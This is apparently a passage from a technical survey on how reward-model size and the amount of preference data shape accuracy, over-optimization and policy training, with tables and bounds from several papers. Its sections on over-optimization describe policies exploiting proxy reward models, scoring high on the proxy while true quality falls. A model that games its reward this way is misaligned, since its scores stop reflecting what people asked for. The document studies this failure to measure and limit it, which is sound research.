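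The best small reward models were trained on the most data. Among the models with up to 4 billion parameters that Fan and colleagues list, the new Skywork models rank highest on RewardBench 2. On the original RewardBench, larger models trained on much less data did well for longer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows 27-billion-parameter models in third, fourth and sixth place in September 2025. Two of them were from Skywork's previous generation, which was trained on about 80,000 pairs.

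A 72-billion-parameter model trained on 130,000 examples has fewer than two examples per million parameters, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models have over 3,000. WorldPM's largest model, trained on 15 million forum pairs, is an exception among large models. If large models do need more pairs, most of the largest open ones were trained on too few, and comparing them with today's small models is a poor way to measure how much size can help.

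### Whether generated labels contain anything new

One can object that all these methods add labels but no new information about people's preferences. A program can label a pair using only what it already contains, so even a million of its labels would not reveal a preference it had missed. If Quan's 14-billion-parameter model had too few human judgments to learn from, generated labels would only repeat the ones it had.

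Skywork's models scored about 74 with labels from AI alone and 83 with a small number of human checks. Tao and colleagues also had a model label new pairs by which answer it assigned the higher probability, but enlarging the dataset eightfold this way lowered the score from 1.49 to 1.32. Adding noise directly to the original representations, without the autoencoder, barely helped.

Labels from existing language models can give a reward model information it lacks, even if those models already had it. The panel of language models that labelled Skywork's pairs averages 86.0% on the seven benchmarks, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained partly on its labels averages almost the same. The Llama model scored lower than the panel on questions with correct answers (83.4% versus 89.6%) but slightly higher on Chatbot Arena votes (77.3% versus 75.7%). Copying the panel's judgments would not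 by itself produce a higher score on human votes. The improvement may have come from the human-checked pairs, or training on millions of labels may have averaged out some of the panel's mistakes.

The web pages contain no explicit judgments, yet they made later human comparisons more useful. If pretraining has already taught a model most of what it needs to judge responses, almost any sensible comparison will help at first. That would also explain why a few hundred thousand good pairs improved Skywork's models so much.

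Benchmarks with AI-made labels could overstate the accuracy of a reward model trained on AI judgments, so tests with human annotators matter more here. On Skywork's own human-annotated test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. *Open Rubric System* (2026) provides outside results on two sets of human-annotated pairs. On writing, the same Skywork model scored 76.3%, compared with 66.5% for its 27-billion-parameter predecessor. On question answering, it scored 64.0%, below the 67.8% of InternLM2's older 20-billion-parameter model.

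Curation is least able to supply information about contested tastes, because Skywork's annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Creative writing makes up about 4% of the pool and role-playing 0.4%, whereas text creation and roleplay account for nearly half of Quan's dialogues. For tasks like those, a larger model may still need more human judgments.

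## How the number of comparisons limits gains from optimisation

Most of the experiments so far scored reward models on fixed test pairs. In practice, developers search for the answers a reward model scores highest, which turns up unusual answers that the model may badly misjudge. A larger reward model trained on too little data could do well on ordinary pairs and still misjudge these answers. Two teams, one in 2022 and one in 2026, measured how much a policy's answers improve when its reward model is trained on more comparisons.

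### High scores for wrong answers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote thousands of answers, and a reward model with 12 million parameters selected the answer it scored highest from larger and larger samples. A much bigger reward model, used in place of human judgment, then scored each selected answer.

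| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Small model's score | Bigger model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model picked the right answer from ten candidates, but from a hundred it picked nonsense that it scored far higher. This is called over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Single questions give erratic results, so Gao and colleagues based their conclusions on averages over many prompts. The last row also shows a weakness in their method, because the bigger model scores a pothole above a sponge.

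Random error alone does not make quality fall. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores one point above average is then half a point better on average, so choosing the highest score still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. For quality to fall, the reward model has to be inaccurate on unusual answers in particular. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. More comparisons can reduce the random error and cover more of the unusual answers.

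### The divergence budget

Researchers measure the strength of optimization by how far it moves a policy from its starting point, usually using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its original one. It is measured in nats and is zero for an unchanged policy. OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case, in which a policy redraws until its answer falls in a chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's original probability, so accepting only the best 1% of answers gives a divergence of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats.

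For best-of-N sampling, the standard formula is

K = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Choosing the best of 16 answers moves the policy by at most 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 by at most 5.9, and the best of 60,000 by at most 10. Earlier papers treated these figures as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that they are upper limits. For instance, a policy that produces only two answers, each half the time, can move by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers are sampled.

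Since K grows only with the logarithm of N, developers who want to optimize harder usually turn to reinforcement learning. It can reach large divergences with less compute than best-of-N, although it needs more nats for the same improvement. In OpenAI's work on projects such as summarization, true quality typically began to fall after about 10 nats. A developer can guard against over-optimization by setting a maximum for K. The right maximum presumably depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on.

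### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring this with human judges would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model. In each pair of answers, it labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized policies against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true result.

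With d as the square root of K, the gold score after best-of-N sampling closely followed

d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the strength of over-optimization. The team chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models withstood optimization better. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, so over-optimization does not require a separate reward model.

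More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. However, Gao and colleagues could not describe how α and β change with the amount of data as cleanly as how they change with model size.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with openly available models and reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Its results don't show whether the effect of proxy size depends on the amount of data, because the experiments varied size only with 46,000 prompts and data only with a 44-million-parameter proxy. The researchers also trained five copies of each proxy with different random seeds and judged every answer by the lowest of its five scores. This prevented over-optimization in best-of-N sampling and still helped with the largest proxy, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Larger proxies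 therefore still made errors that differed between seeds, much as Quan's did.

### New comparisons against repeated ones

Gao and colleagues found that proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger proxies did not need much less data than small ones to pass this threshold. Beyond it, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

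That last finding is a positive interaction between model size and data, and it is the clearest support for Quan's explanation among the early experiments. The threshold also supports it, since a larger model brought almost no benefit until there were more than 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues caution that their failure to find an earlier threshold for larger proxies may be peculiar to their setup, because other experiments at OpenAI had contradicted it. Quan's smallest training sample, at most 2,200 dialogues, was close to the threshold, yet the 14-billion-parameter model already led the 1.8-billion-parameter one by 2.4 points at that size.

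The team also checked whether the proxies just needed more updates, by training them with either four passes over 2,000 comparisons or one pass over 8,000. Most studies of reward models lack this control. The table gives the held-out loss, averaged over proxy sizes. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693.

| Training | Updates | Held-out loss | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 31 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
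| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 125 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 125 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Quadrupling the updates on the same comparisons hardly changed the loss and did not change the gold score. With new comparisons, the same number of updates reduced the loss about four times as far below the guessing level. At this scale, the proxies were limited by data rather than by the number of updates. The team averaged over proxy sizes, so the control does not show whether data limited the larger proxies more than the smaller ones.

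Two features of the design could also exaggerate the interaction. Most of the proxies were far smaller than Quan's smallest model, and a proxy with a few million parameters may be unable to use extra comparisons at all. The larger proxies came from the same GPT-3 family as the gold model, which may have made its preferences unusually easy for them to learn. In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues add that their method understates over-optimization, probably by a larger margin as a proxy approaches the gold model's size.

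They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. If so, the loss curves in earlier sections are a reasonably good predictor of how well reward models withstand optimization.

### A limit set by the data

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied the missing rule for data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They started from a simplified model of the problem. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Only some of the answers are relevant to any one prompt. The original policy picks among the relevant ones without regard to reward. The trained policy has also seen the labels on a set of comparisons. Its gain is the average gold reward of its choices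 minus the average for the original policy, and the paper proves that

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ | Standard deviation of the gold rewards |
| K | Divergence budget, in nats |
| M | Number of comparisons |
| p | Probability that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt |
| log | Natural logarithm |

p measures how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The min means that the smaller of the budget and the logarithm of the amount of data sets the limit.

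The proof treats the two limits separately. For the budget, take any positive number t and multiply each chosen answer's reward, measured from the average, by t. A standard inequality from information theory says that the average of any quantity under a new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the old policy. For normally distributed rewards, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. So t times the gain is at most K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

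gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, so we can choose t = √(2K)/σ, which minimises the right-hand side and gives σ√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so picking an unlabelled answer gains nothing on average. Of the 2M answers, about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Even given their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best of them, or an unlabelled answer if all of them were below average.

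It remains to calculate how good the best of 2pM answers can be. Call its advantage over the average Z, counted as zero if it is negative. The exponential of tZ is at most 1 plus the sum of the exponentials for all the relevant answers, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) times e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

t × average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2.

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Noisy labels do not change the result, because we already assumed that the policy has perfect knowledge of every labelled answer.

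Aouad and colleagues show that a real policy can get near this limit if all M comparisons are used to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers. The labels then give the full ranking of those answers. When the budget and the data are both large, the gain comes within a factor of √2 of the limit. For noisy labels, Aouad and colleagues rank each answer by the share of its comparisons that it won, and the loss from labelling errors disappears as the data grow.

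The result about the budget is older. Gao and colleagues had observed that proxy scores rise roughly with √K, and Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no training method can beat that rate unless extreme rewards are more common than in a normal distribution. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the exact best gain for any distribution of rewards in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. In their tests on safety and summarization, best-of-N came close to this optimum, while three common training methods fell well short. They also proved that the loss from using a proxy grows exponentially as the proxy's errors grow or as the penalty on divergence shrinks. Neither paper covers how many comparisons the reward model needs.

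### What doubling the data is worth

If a developer with 100,000 comparisons buys 100,000 more, the benefit depends on p, which nobody has measured, so the table gives the limit on the gain for three values of p. The last column shows the budget at which the data, rather than K, set the limit after the purchase.

| p | Limit with 100,000 | Limit with 200,000 | Value of doubling | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
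| 1 | 4.94σ | 5.08σ | 0.14σ | 12.9 nats |
| 0.01 | 3.90σ | 4.07σ | 0.17σ | 8.3 nats |
| 0.0001 | 2.47σ | 2.73σ | 0.26σ | 3.7 nats |

Doubling the number of comparisons, M, raises the limit on gains from optimisation by between 3% and 10%, but the developer also has to optimise harder to benefit in full. The doubling adds at most 0.69 nats to the useful optimisation budget. In best-of-N sampling, using that addition means roughly doubling N, the number of answers sampled per prompt.

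With best-of-16, the budget of 1.8 nats limits the gain to 1.9σ in all three rows, and more comparisons do not raise that limit. Real reward models can still improve because they start well below the limit. In Tao and colleagues' experiments with best-of-16, for example, scores kept rising as the dataset grew from 1,000 pairs to several thousand.

### From 600 comparisons to 300,000

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model from NVIDIA and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and used a 4-billion-parameter policy to generate 600 answers to each. They paired off the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt, then enlarged the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000.

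To test a proxy, they used it to choose among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers to favor high scores and imitates ideal reinforcement learning. For each combination of proxy, labels and method, they fitted the peak scores of ten models with the line a + b f(M), where f was √log M, log M, √M or M itself. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains, for seven of the ten combinations.

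| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Clean | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
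| 4B | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

√log M again fitted best in the other three, all with clean labels. Its R² was 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy under both methods and 0.972 for the 4B proxy under best-of-N.

The data clearly rule out gains in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence on whether gains follow √log M or log M. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fit better by a statistically significant margin. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fit slightly better. The two curves are hard to distinguish because they have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When matched at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise.

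For a developer, it hardly matters whether gains follow the √log M curve or Bai and colleagues' accuracy formula. On the √log M curve, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three-quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200. Each doubling stays worthwhile, but the later one takes 250 times as many new comparisons. Bai and colleagues' formula, which gives a constant gain per doubling, leads to nearly the same result.

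The rule fitted even though the theory assumes normally distributed rewards and the real ones were not quite normal. In the four prompts the team examined, very bad answers were more common than very good ones.

### Whether larger proxies gain more from each doubling

Quan's explanation predicts a steeper slope b for larger proxies. The bound cannot confirm or rule this out, because it limits what any policy could learn from M comparisons and does not depend on the reward model's size. A larger reward model could come closer to the limit in two ways, with opposite consequences.

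A larger model might achieve a larger fixed share of the possible gain. With p at 0.01, doubling 100,000 comparisons would add 0.14σ for a model that achieves 80% of the limit and 0.10σ for one that achieves 60%, so the gap between them would widen. Alternatively, a larger model might be better at applying what it learned from one prompt to another, as if p were higher. It would then start further ahead but gain less from each doubling, as the table of values for p shows, and the gap would narrow. This second possibility is conjecture beyond the paper, but it would explain why Shen and colleagues' larger models gained less from extra pairs.

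The experiment could distinguish the two, because the team trained three model sizes from one family on the same comparisons in the same order. An appendix figure plots the fitted lines for every size, but the paper never compares their slopes, and its statistical tests only assess which curve fits best. R² can be high whether the lines are steeper, flatter or parallel.

M and √M, which both describe gains that arrive late, fitted the larger proxies worse than the smaller ones. With clean labels and tilting, the R² for √M fell from 0.795 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.721 at 4 billion, while the R² for √log M fell only from 0.991 to 0.970. The larger proxy therefore seems to have made a greater share of its total gain with relatively few comparisons. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in accuracy. This counts only mildly against Quan's explanation, because a larger model can still gain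 more in absolute terms at every stage.

The number of updates is a more serious problem. Each update used 600 comparisons and each run made a single pass, so the smallest dataset provided one update and the largest 500. Given how the paper spaced its dataset sizes, about half of the ten models behind each line had a dozen updates or fewer. Gao and colleagues' control suggests that distinct comparisons matter more than updates, but their shortest run still had 31 updates. Training one model on 4,800 comparisons for eight passes and another on 38,400 for one pass would give both 64 updates and show how much of the curve comes from the amount of data.

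The dataset's 300,000 comparisons also cover only 1,000 prompts, whereas Quan's 21,680 dialogues each end in a different request. Because the team always added each prompt together with its 300 comparisons, the rule may describe the value of new prompts more than that of new comparisons. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt might see faster gains at first. A single model produced every label, and its preferences are more uniform than those of a group of people, even when the team added random noise.

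### Comparisons chosen with the rewards in mind

The bound assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. Using some knowledge of the rewards to pick pairs can make each comparison more informative. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) pairs the best of several generated answers to each prompt with a random one or with the worst. On prompts from UltraFeedback, it reports the same accuracy from 2,048 pairs built from 16 answers each as from 8,192 pairs built from two.

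The advantage is smaller than it looks because the 2,048 pairs required twice as many generated answers, and an existing reward model had to pick the best of each 16. People would need up to 15 comparisons per prompt to find the best answer, or up to about 31,000 in total. The method therefore suits developers who already have a good automatic judge and want to use it to train another model. The extra answers stopped helping when there were plenty of pairs.

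Another way to use knowledge of the rewards is to collect comparisons in rounds on the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model each time, as Meta did for Llama 2. From their formula for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by

βd log k.

Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. The benefit grows with β, so smaller reward models, which over-optimize more, should gain most from fresh labels. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which presumably requires the same number of new comparisons each time, and the team did not test it.

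## Larger reward models in policy training

Developers mostly use reward models to train policies, so a larger one is worth using only if the policy improves. In most experiments it does, even with a fixed dataset, though often only slightly. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found much clearer gains in a study of short stories, using almost exactly as many preference pairs as Quan had dialogues. They also found that a reward model can become more accurate yet train worse policies.

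### Small improvements at 32 and 70 billion parameters

*Does RLHF Scale?*, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models to find out which parts of RLHF benefit from more computing power. It trained two reward models, with 9 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of chat, mathematics and programming data, then used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy with two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO. In both algorithms, the policy writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. PPO also trains a second model to estimate the expected score, while GRPO compares each answer with the others for the same prompt.

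The table gives the policy's average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. It was 50.7% before RLHF.

| Algorithm | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model | Size gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3% | 53.5% | 1.2 points |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 1.6 points |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0% | 53.6% | 0.6 points |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1% | 53.9% | 0.8 points |

The larger reward model did better in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.9 points per doubling of parameters. These gains are small in absolute terms, but so was the total benefit of RLHF here. With PPO and four answers per prompt, the 9B reward model raised the policy's average by 1.6 points, and the gain with the 32B model was about three-quarters larger.

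The same reward models improved answers considerably more in best-of-N sampling than in policy training, so they could identify better answers that the policy did not learn to write. This is another possible reason for a small gain from a larger reward model, and it does not depend on how many preference pairs the reward model was trained on.

In a separate experiment, the team varied the training data using 11,000 mathematics questions with solutions marked right or wrong. Adding questions and adding solutions per question both improved best-of-N results, but adding questions helped more. With 55,000 examples in total, 11,000 questions with five solutions each trained a better reward model than 1,375 questions with 40 solutions each. The team did not compare reward model sizes in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 32B model would have gained more from extra questions.

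In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied both reward model size and training data. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on UltraFeedback alone and on a mixture that added five other datasets. They used each of the four reward models to choose the best of 16 answers and to train a 13-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the 70B reward model's lead over the 13B one, in percentage points.

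| Measure | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 12.6 | −5.9 |
| Best of 16 answers | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Trained policy, average of all tests | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Trained policy, grade-school mathematics | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Trained policy, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

The gain from a larger reward model was smaller with the larger dataset on four of the five measures, all but AlpacaEval 2, whereas Quan's explanation predicts a larger gain. The datasets differ in content as well as size, as they do in WorldPM's grid. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy Stack Exchange pairs in the mixture made the 70B model worse at judging programs because it had more capacity to fit them.

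The results in the bottom three rows also depend on the prompts used to train the policy. Those policies trained on UltraFeedback prompts, few of which would draw on a reward model's skill in mathematics. When the team switched to prompts from the training set of the grade-school mathematics test, both 70B reward models produced large improvements, and the best policy's score rose from 46% to 62%. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, switching away from UltraFeedback prompts made the policy worse. A developer who tests a large reward model on easy or familiar prompts could therefore miss most of its advantage.

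### Differences that RewardBench hardly shows

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, compares Qwen2.5 reward models of four sizes trained on 82,000 preference pairs. RewardBench accuracy rose from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 93.2% at 14 billion, 93.6% at 32 billion and 95.2% at 72 billion, an average gain of less than one point per doubling in size.

The policies differed more. Each reward model was used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy, and the largest produced the best results on Arena-Hard after a correction for style. The policy trained with it also scored about 3 points higher on a mathematics competition than the one trained with the smallest, while programming results differed by less than a point. Training with the 7B reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer. It also tended to collapse, and the developers needed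 several stabilizing techniques to extend the usable part of a run from 350 to 950 steps. Training with the 72B model and a different policy was stable without these techniques.

A larger reward model can be much better for training a policy even when its benchmark accuracy has nearly levelled off. The developers suggest that gains above 90% on RewardBench matter less than whether a policy can exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

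They also tried starting the 72B reward model from WorldPM, which had already trained on 15 million forum pairs. This helped early in training, but the ordinary 72B model caught up and finished slightly ahead on RewardBench, at 95.2% against 94.1%. If 82,000 pairs had been far too few for a model of this size, the benefit from the forum pairs should have lasted. But both scores were close to the maximum, where a benefit would be hard to see.

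### Judges for short stories

Raychev and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write their verdict as text instead of returning a score. Each judge reads a prompt and two stories and names the better story. An Answer-Only judge outputs A or B immediately, and learned by predicting the labels in the training data. A Thinking judge writes out its reasoning first. It learned through GRPO, making eight attempts at each comparison and receiving a reward for each attempt that reached the right verdict. The two kinds of judge therefore differ in training method as well as in whether they reason.

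The stories came from Reddit, where the number of votes shows which of two stories on the same prompt readers preferred. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gold model, on 21,000 such pairs. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The team then used it to relabel another 21,827 pairs and trained judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels. The study is close to Quan's in the amount of data and also in subject, since most of Quan's dialogues, like the stories, had no single correct answer.

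To train a policy, the team used online DPO (direct preference optimization). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts cancel out, the pair is dropped. Otherwise, training makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. Let g(y) be the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing story y and the probability under a frozen reference policy. The loss for a winner w and a loser l is

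−ln [1 / (1 + e^(−β(g(w) − g(l))))].

This is the loss used to train ordinary reward models, with βg(y) in place of the score. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. The method is called online because each new pair comes from the current policy. The judge therefore assesses stories that look less and less like the human-written ones it was trained on.

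Every ten training steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold model compared stories from different policies and training stages, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

### Gains up to 14 billion parameters

The team fitted a linear regression to the policies' Elo ratings, with the logarithms of policy size and judge size as inputs. Each doubling of the judge's parameters was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for the policy with Answer-Only judges and 116 with Thinking judges. These gains correspond to winning about 69% and 66% of comparisons judged by the gold model against a policy trained by a judge half the size.

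The next table gives the ratings of a policy with 4 billion parameters for the upper part of this line. Each rating is the average of the five best-rated stages of one training run.

| Judge | Answer-Only | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

The policy kept improving as Answer-Only judges grew well beyond its own size. For a 4B policy, replacing a 4B judge with a 14B one added 163 points, nearly as much as the 178 points from keeping the 4B judge and doubling the policy to 8B. The larger judge may be cheaper for a developer because it costs money only during training.

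*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which uses a 120-billion-parameter gold judge, also found that among judges that don't reason, larger ones generally delayed over-optimization and brought the policy to a higher peak. Every policy had still badly over-optimized by the end.

The 8B Thinking judge did slightly better than the 14B one. The 51-point gap could easily be chance, because it is about as large as the typical error of the fitted line and each rating comes from a single run.

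The 163-point gain is 90 points per doubling, below the fitted average of 136, so the smaller judges must have gained faster. Quan's explanation would predict this slowdown on a fixed dataset, but so would most other explanations. The Answer-Only judges show no sign of a slowdown in their last step, where they gained 117 points over less than one doubling, slightly above the average rate.

About 21,800 pairs were therefore enough for a 14-billion-parameter judge to outperform smaller ones by a wide margin. Quan's 14-billion-parameter model gained little from its size on a dataset just as large, so the number of pairs alone cannot explain that small gain. Label noise may explain part of the difference. One model labelled all of the stories, and a judge can learn one model's preferences more easily than those of many annotators. The 4B Thinking judge matched more than 80% of the gold labels,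 compared with 58 to 61% for Quan's ordinary reward models.

The type of reward model may matter too. Quan's models return a score, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such models gain only marginally in benchmark accuracy from 7 or 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, whereas generative ones gain substantially from 7 billion to 32 billion.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

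Raychev and colleagues also saved the 4B Thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy on held-out human stories rose steadily, from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. However, the 250-step version produced a better policy than the 300-step version.

The judge was undertrained at 250 steps by the usual standard, because its accuracy was still rising. If this run used the team's usual 16 comparisons per step, 300 steps covered 4,800 comparisons, about a ninth of those available, counting each pair in both orders. The last 50 steps therefore gave the judge new comparisons as well as more updates, so repeated passes over a small dataset could not have caused its decline in usefulness. The exact turning point means little, because the result comes from one judge size and a shorter policy run than the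 main experiments.

Comparing the two kinds of judge gives a similar result. Thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with Answer-Only judges were rated higher in seven of eight matched settings, with an average lead of 126 points at their peaks. Policies trained with Thinking judges also lost more of their rating after the peak. In one clear case of over-optimization, a policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

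Raychev and colleagues suggest that because GRPO rewards the verdict and not the reasoning that leads to it, a judge could learn reasoning that works on stories written by humans but fails on stories written by the policy. They did not test this.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason for part of this gap. In algorithms like PPO and GRPO, a policy learns from differences between the scores of its own answers. A reward model may rank those answers perfectly but give them nearly equal scores, and then the policy has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of the scores, which equals half the average squared difference between two answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

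variance^(−1/3).

If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles.

One test of the theory used an artificial reward model, made by compressing the scores of the model that defined true quality in the experiment. This lowered the variance of the scores without changing their order. The artificial model was therefore 100% accurate, but it improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass over the prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, which has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because policies trained with inaccurate reward models stop improving sooner and may get worse.

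A larger reward model could therefore train a policy faster than a smaller one of equal accuracy if it separated the policy's answers more widely. Razin and colleagues did not test this. Their result also doesn't apply directly to the story judges, because online DPO uses verdicts rather than scores. In online DPO, two judges with the same error rate can train different policies if they err on different pairs, or if one contradicts itself more often and so discards more pairs.

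Accuracy should be a better guide to best-of-N sampling than to RLHF, because best-of-N ignores the sizes of the scores. *RewardBench 2* found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted best-of-N results for 113 reward models. RLHF results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model descended from the same language model. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between generative reward models' accuracy on three benchmarks and the quality of the policies trained with them. On one of the benchmarks, a stricter score based also on the logic behind the verdict correlated with policy quality at 0.95.

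The choice of test pairs explains some of the weak correlations. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the policy's improvement and was much less predictive of it than accuracy on the policy's training prompts. Testing a reward model on the policy's own prompts and answers is therefore better than relying on a public benchmark, and it takes little extra work.

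A larger judge can also lead to a worse policy when a shortage of preference data cannot be the cause. *EvoLM* (2026) used unmodified Qwen3 models, with no training on preference pairs, to grade answers against written criteria that another model learned to produce. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 34.0% with a 0.6B judge to 62.3% with a 14B one. But the 1.7B judge led to the best policy, with an average score of 69.3%, compared with 66.5 to 69.0% for larger judges. The paper suggests that larger judges can interpret vague criteria, which reduces the pressure to write precise ones.

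### Open questions about the story judges

Every judge in the story experiment had the same pairs available, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the effect of judge size depends on the amount of data. Larger judges gained a lot from about 21,800 pairs, but they might have gained still more from 200,000. The line of best fit only describes 16 training runs. The team calculated it after the fact, using six coefficients, and had picked each run's best stages with the same gold model that rated them.

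The gold model is another weakness. It was trained on votes on human-written stories, and nobody checked its ratings of the policies' stories against those of human readers. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated stage of the Answer-Only policy began with the same line, which readers would probably dislike. The judges also come from the same Qwen3 family as the gold model, so larger judges may resemble it more closely. This would exaggerate the benefit of size, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

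A second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It preferred the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42 to 63%). This result neither confirms nor refutes the advantage of Answer-Only judges. The test did not compare policies trained by judges of different sizes, so the gold model is the only evidence for the 136 and 116 points.

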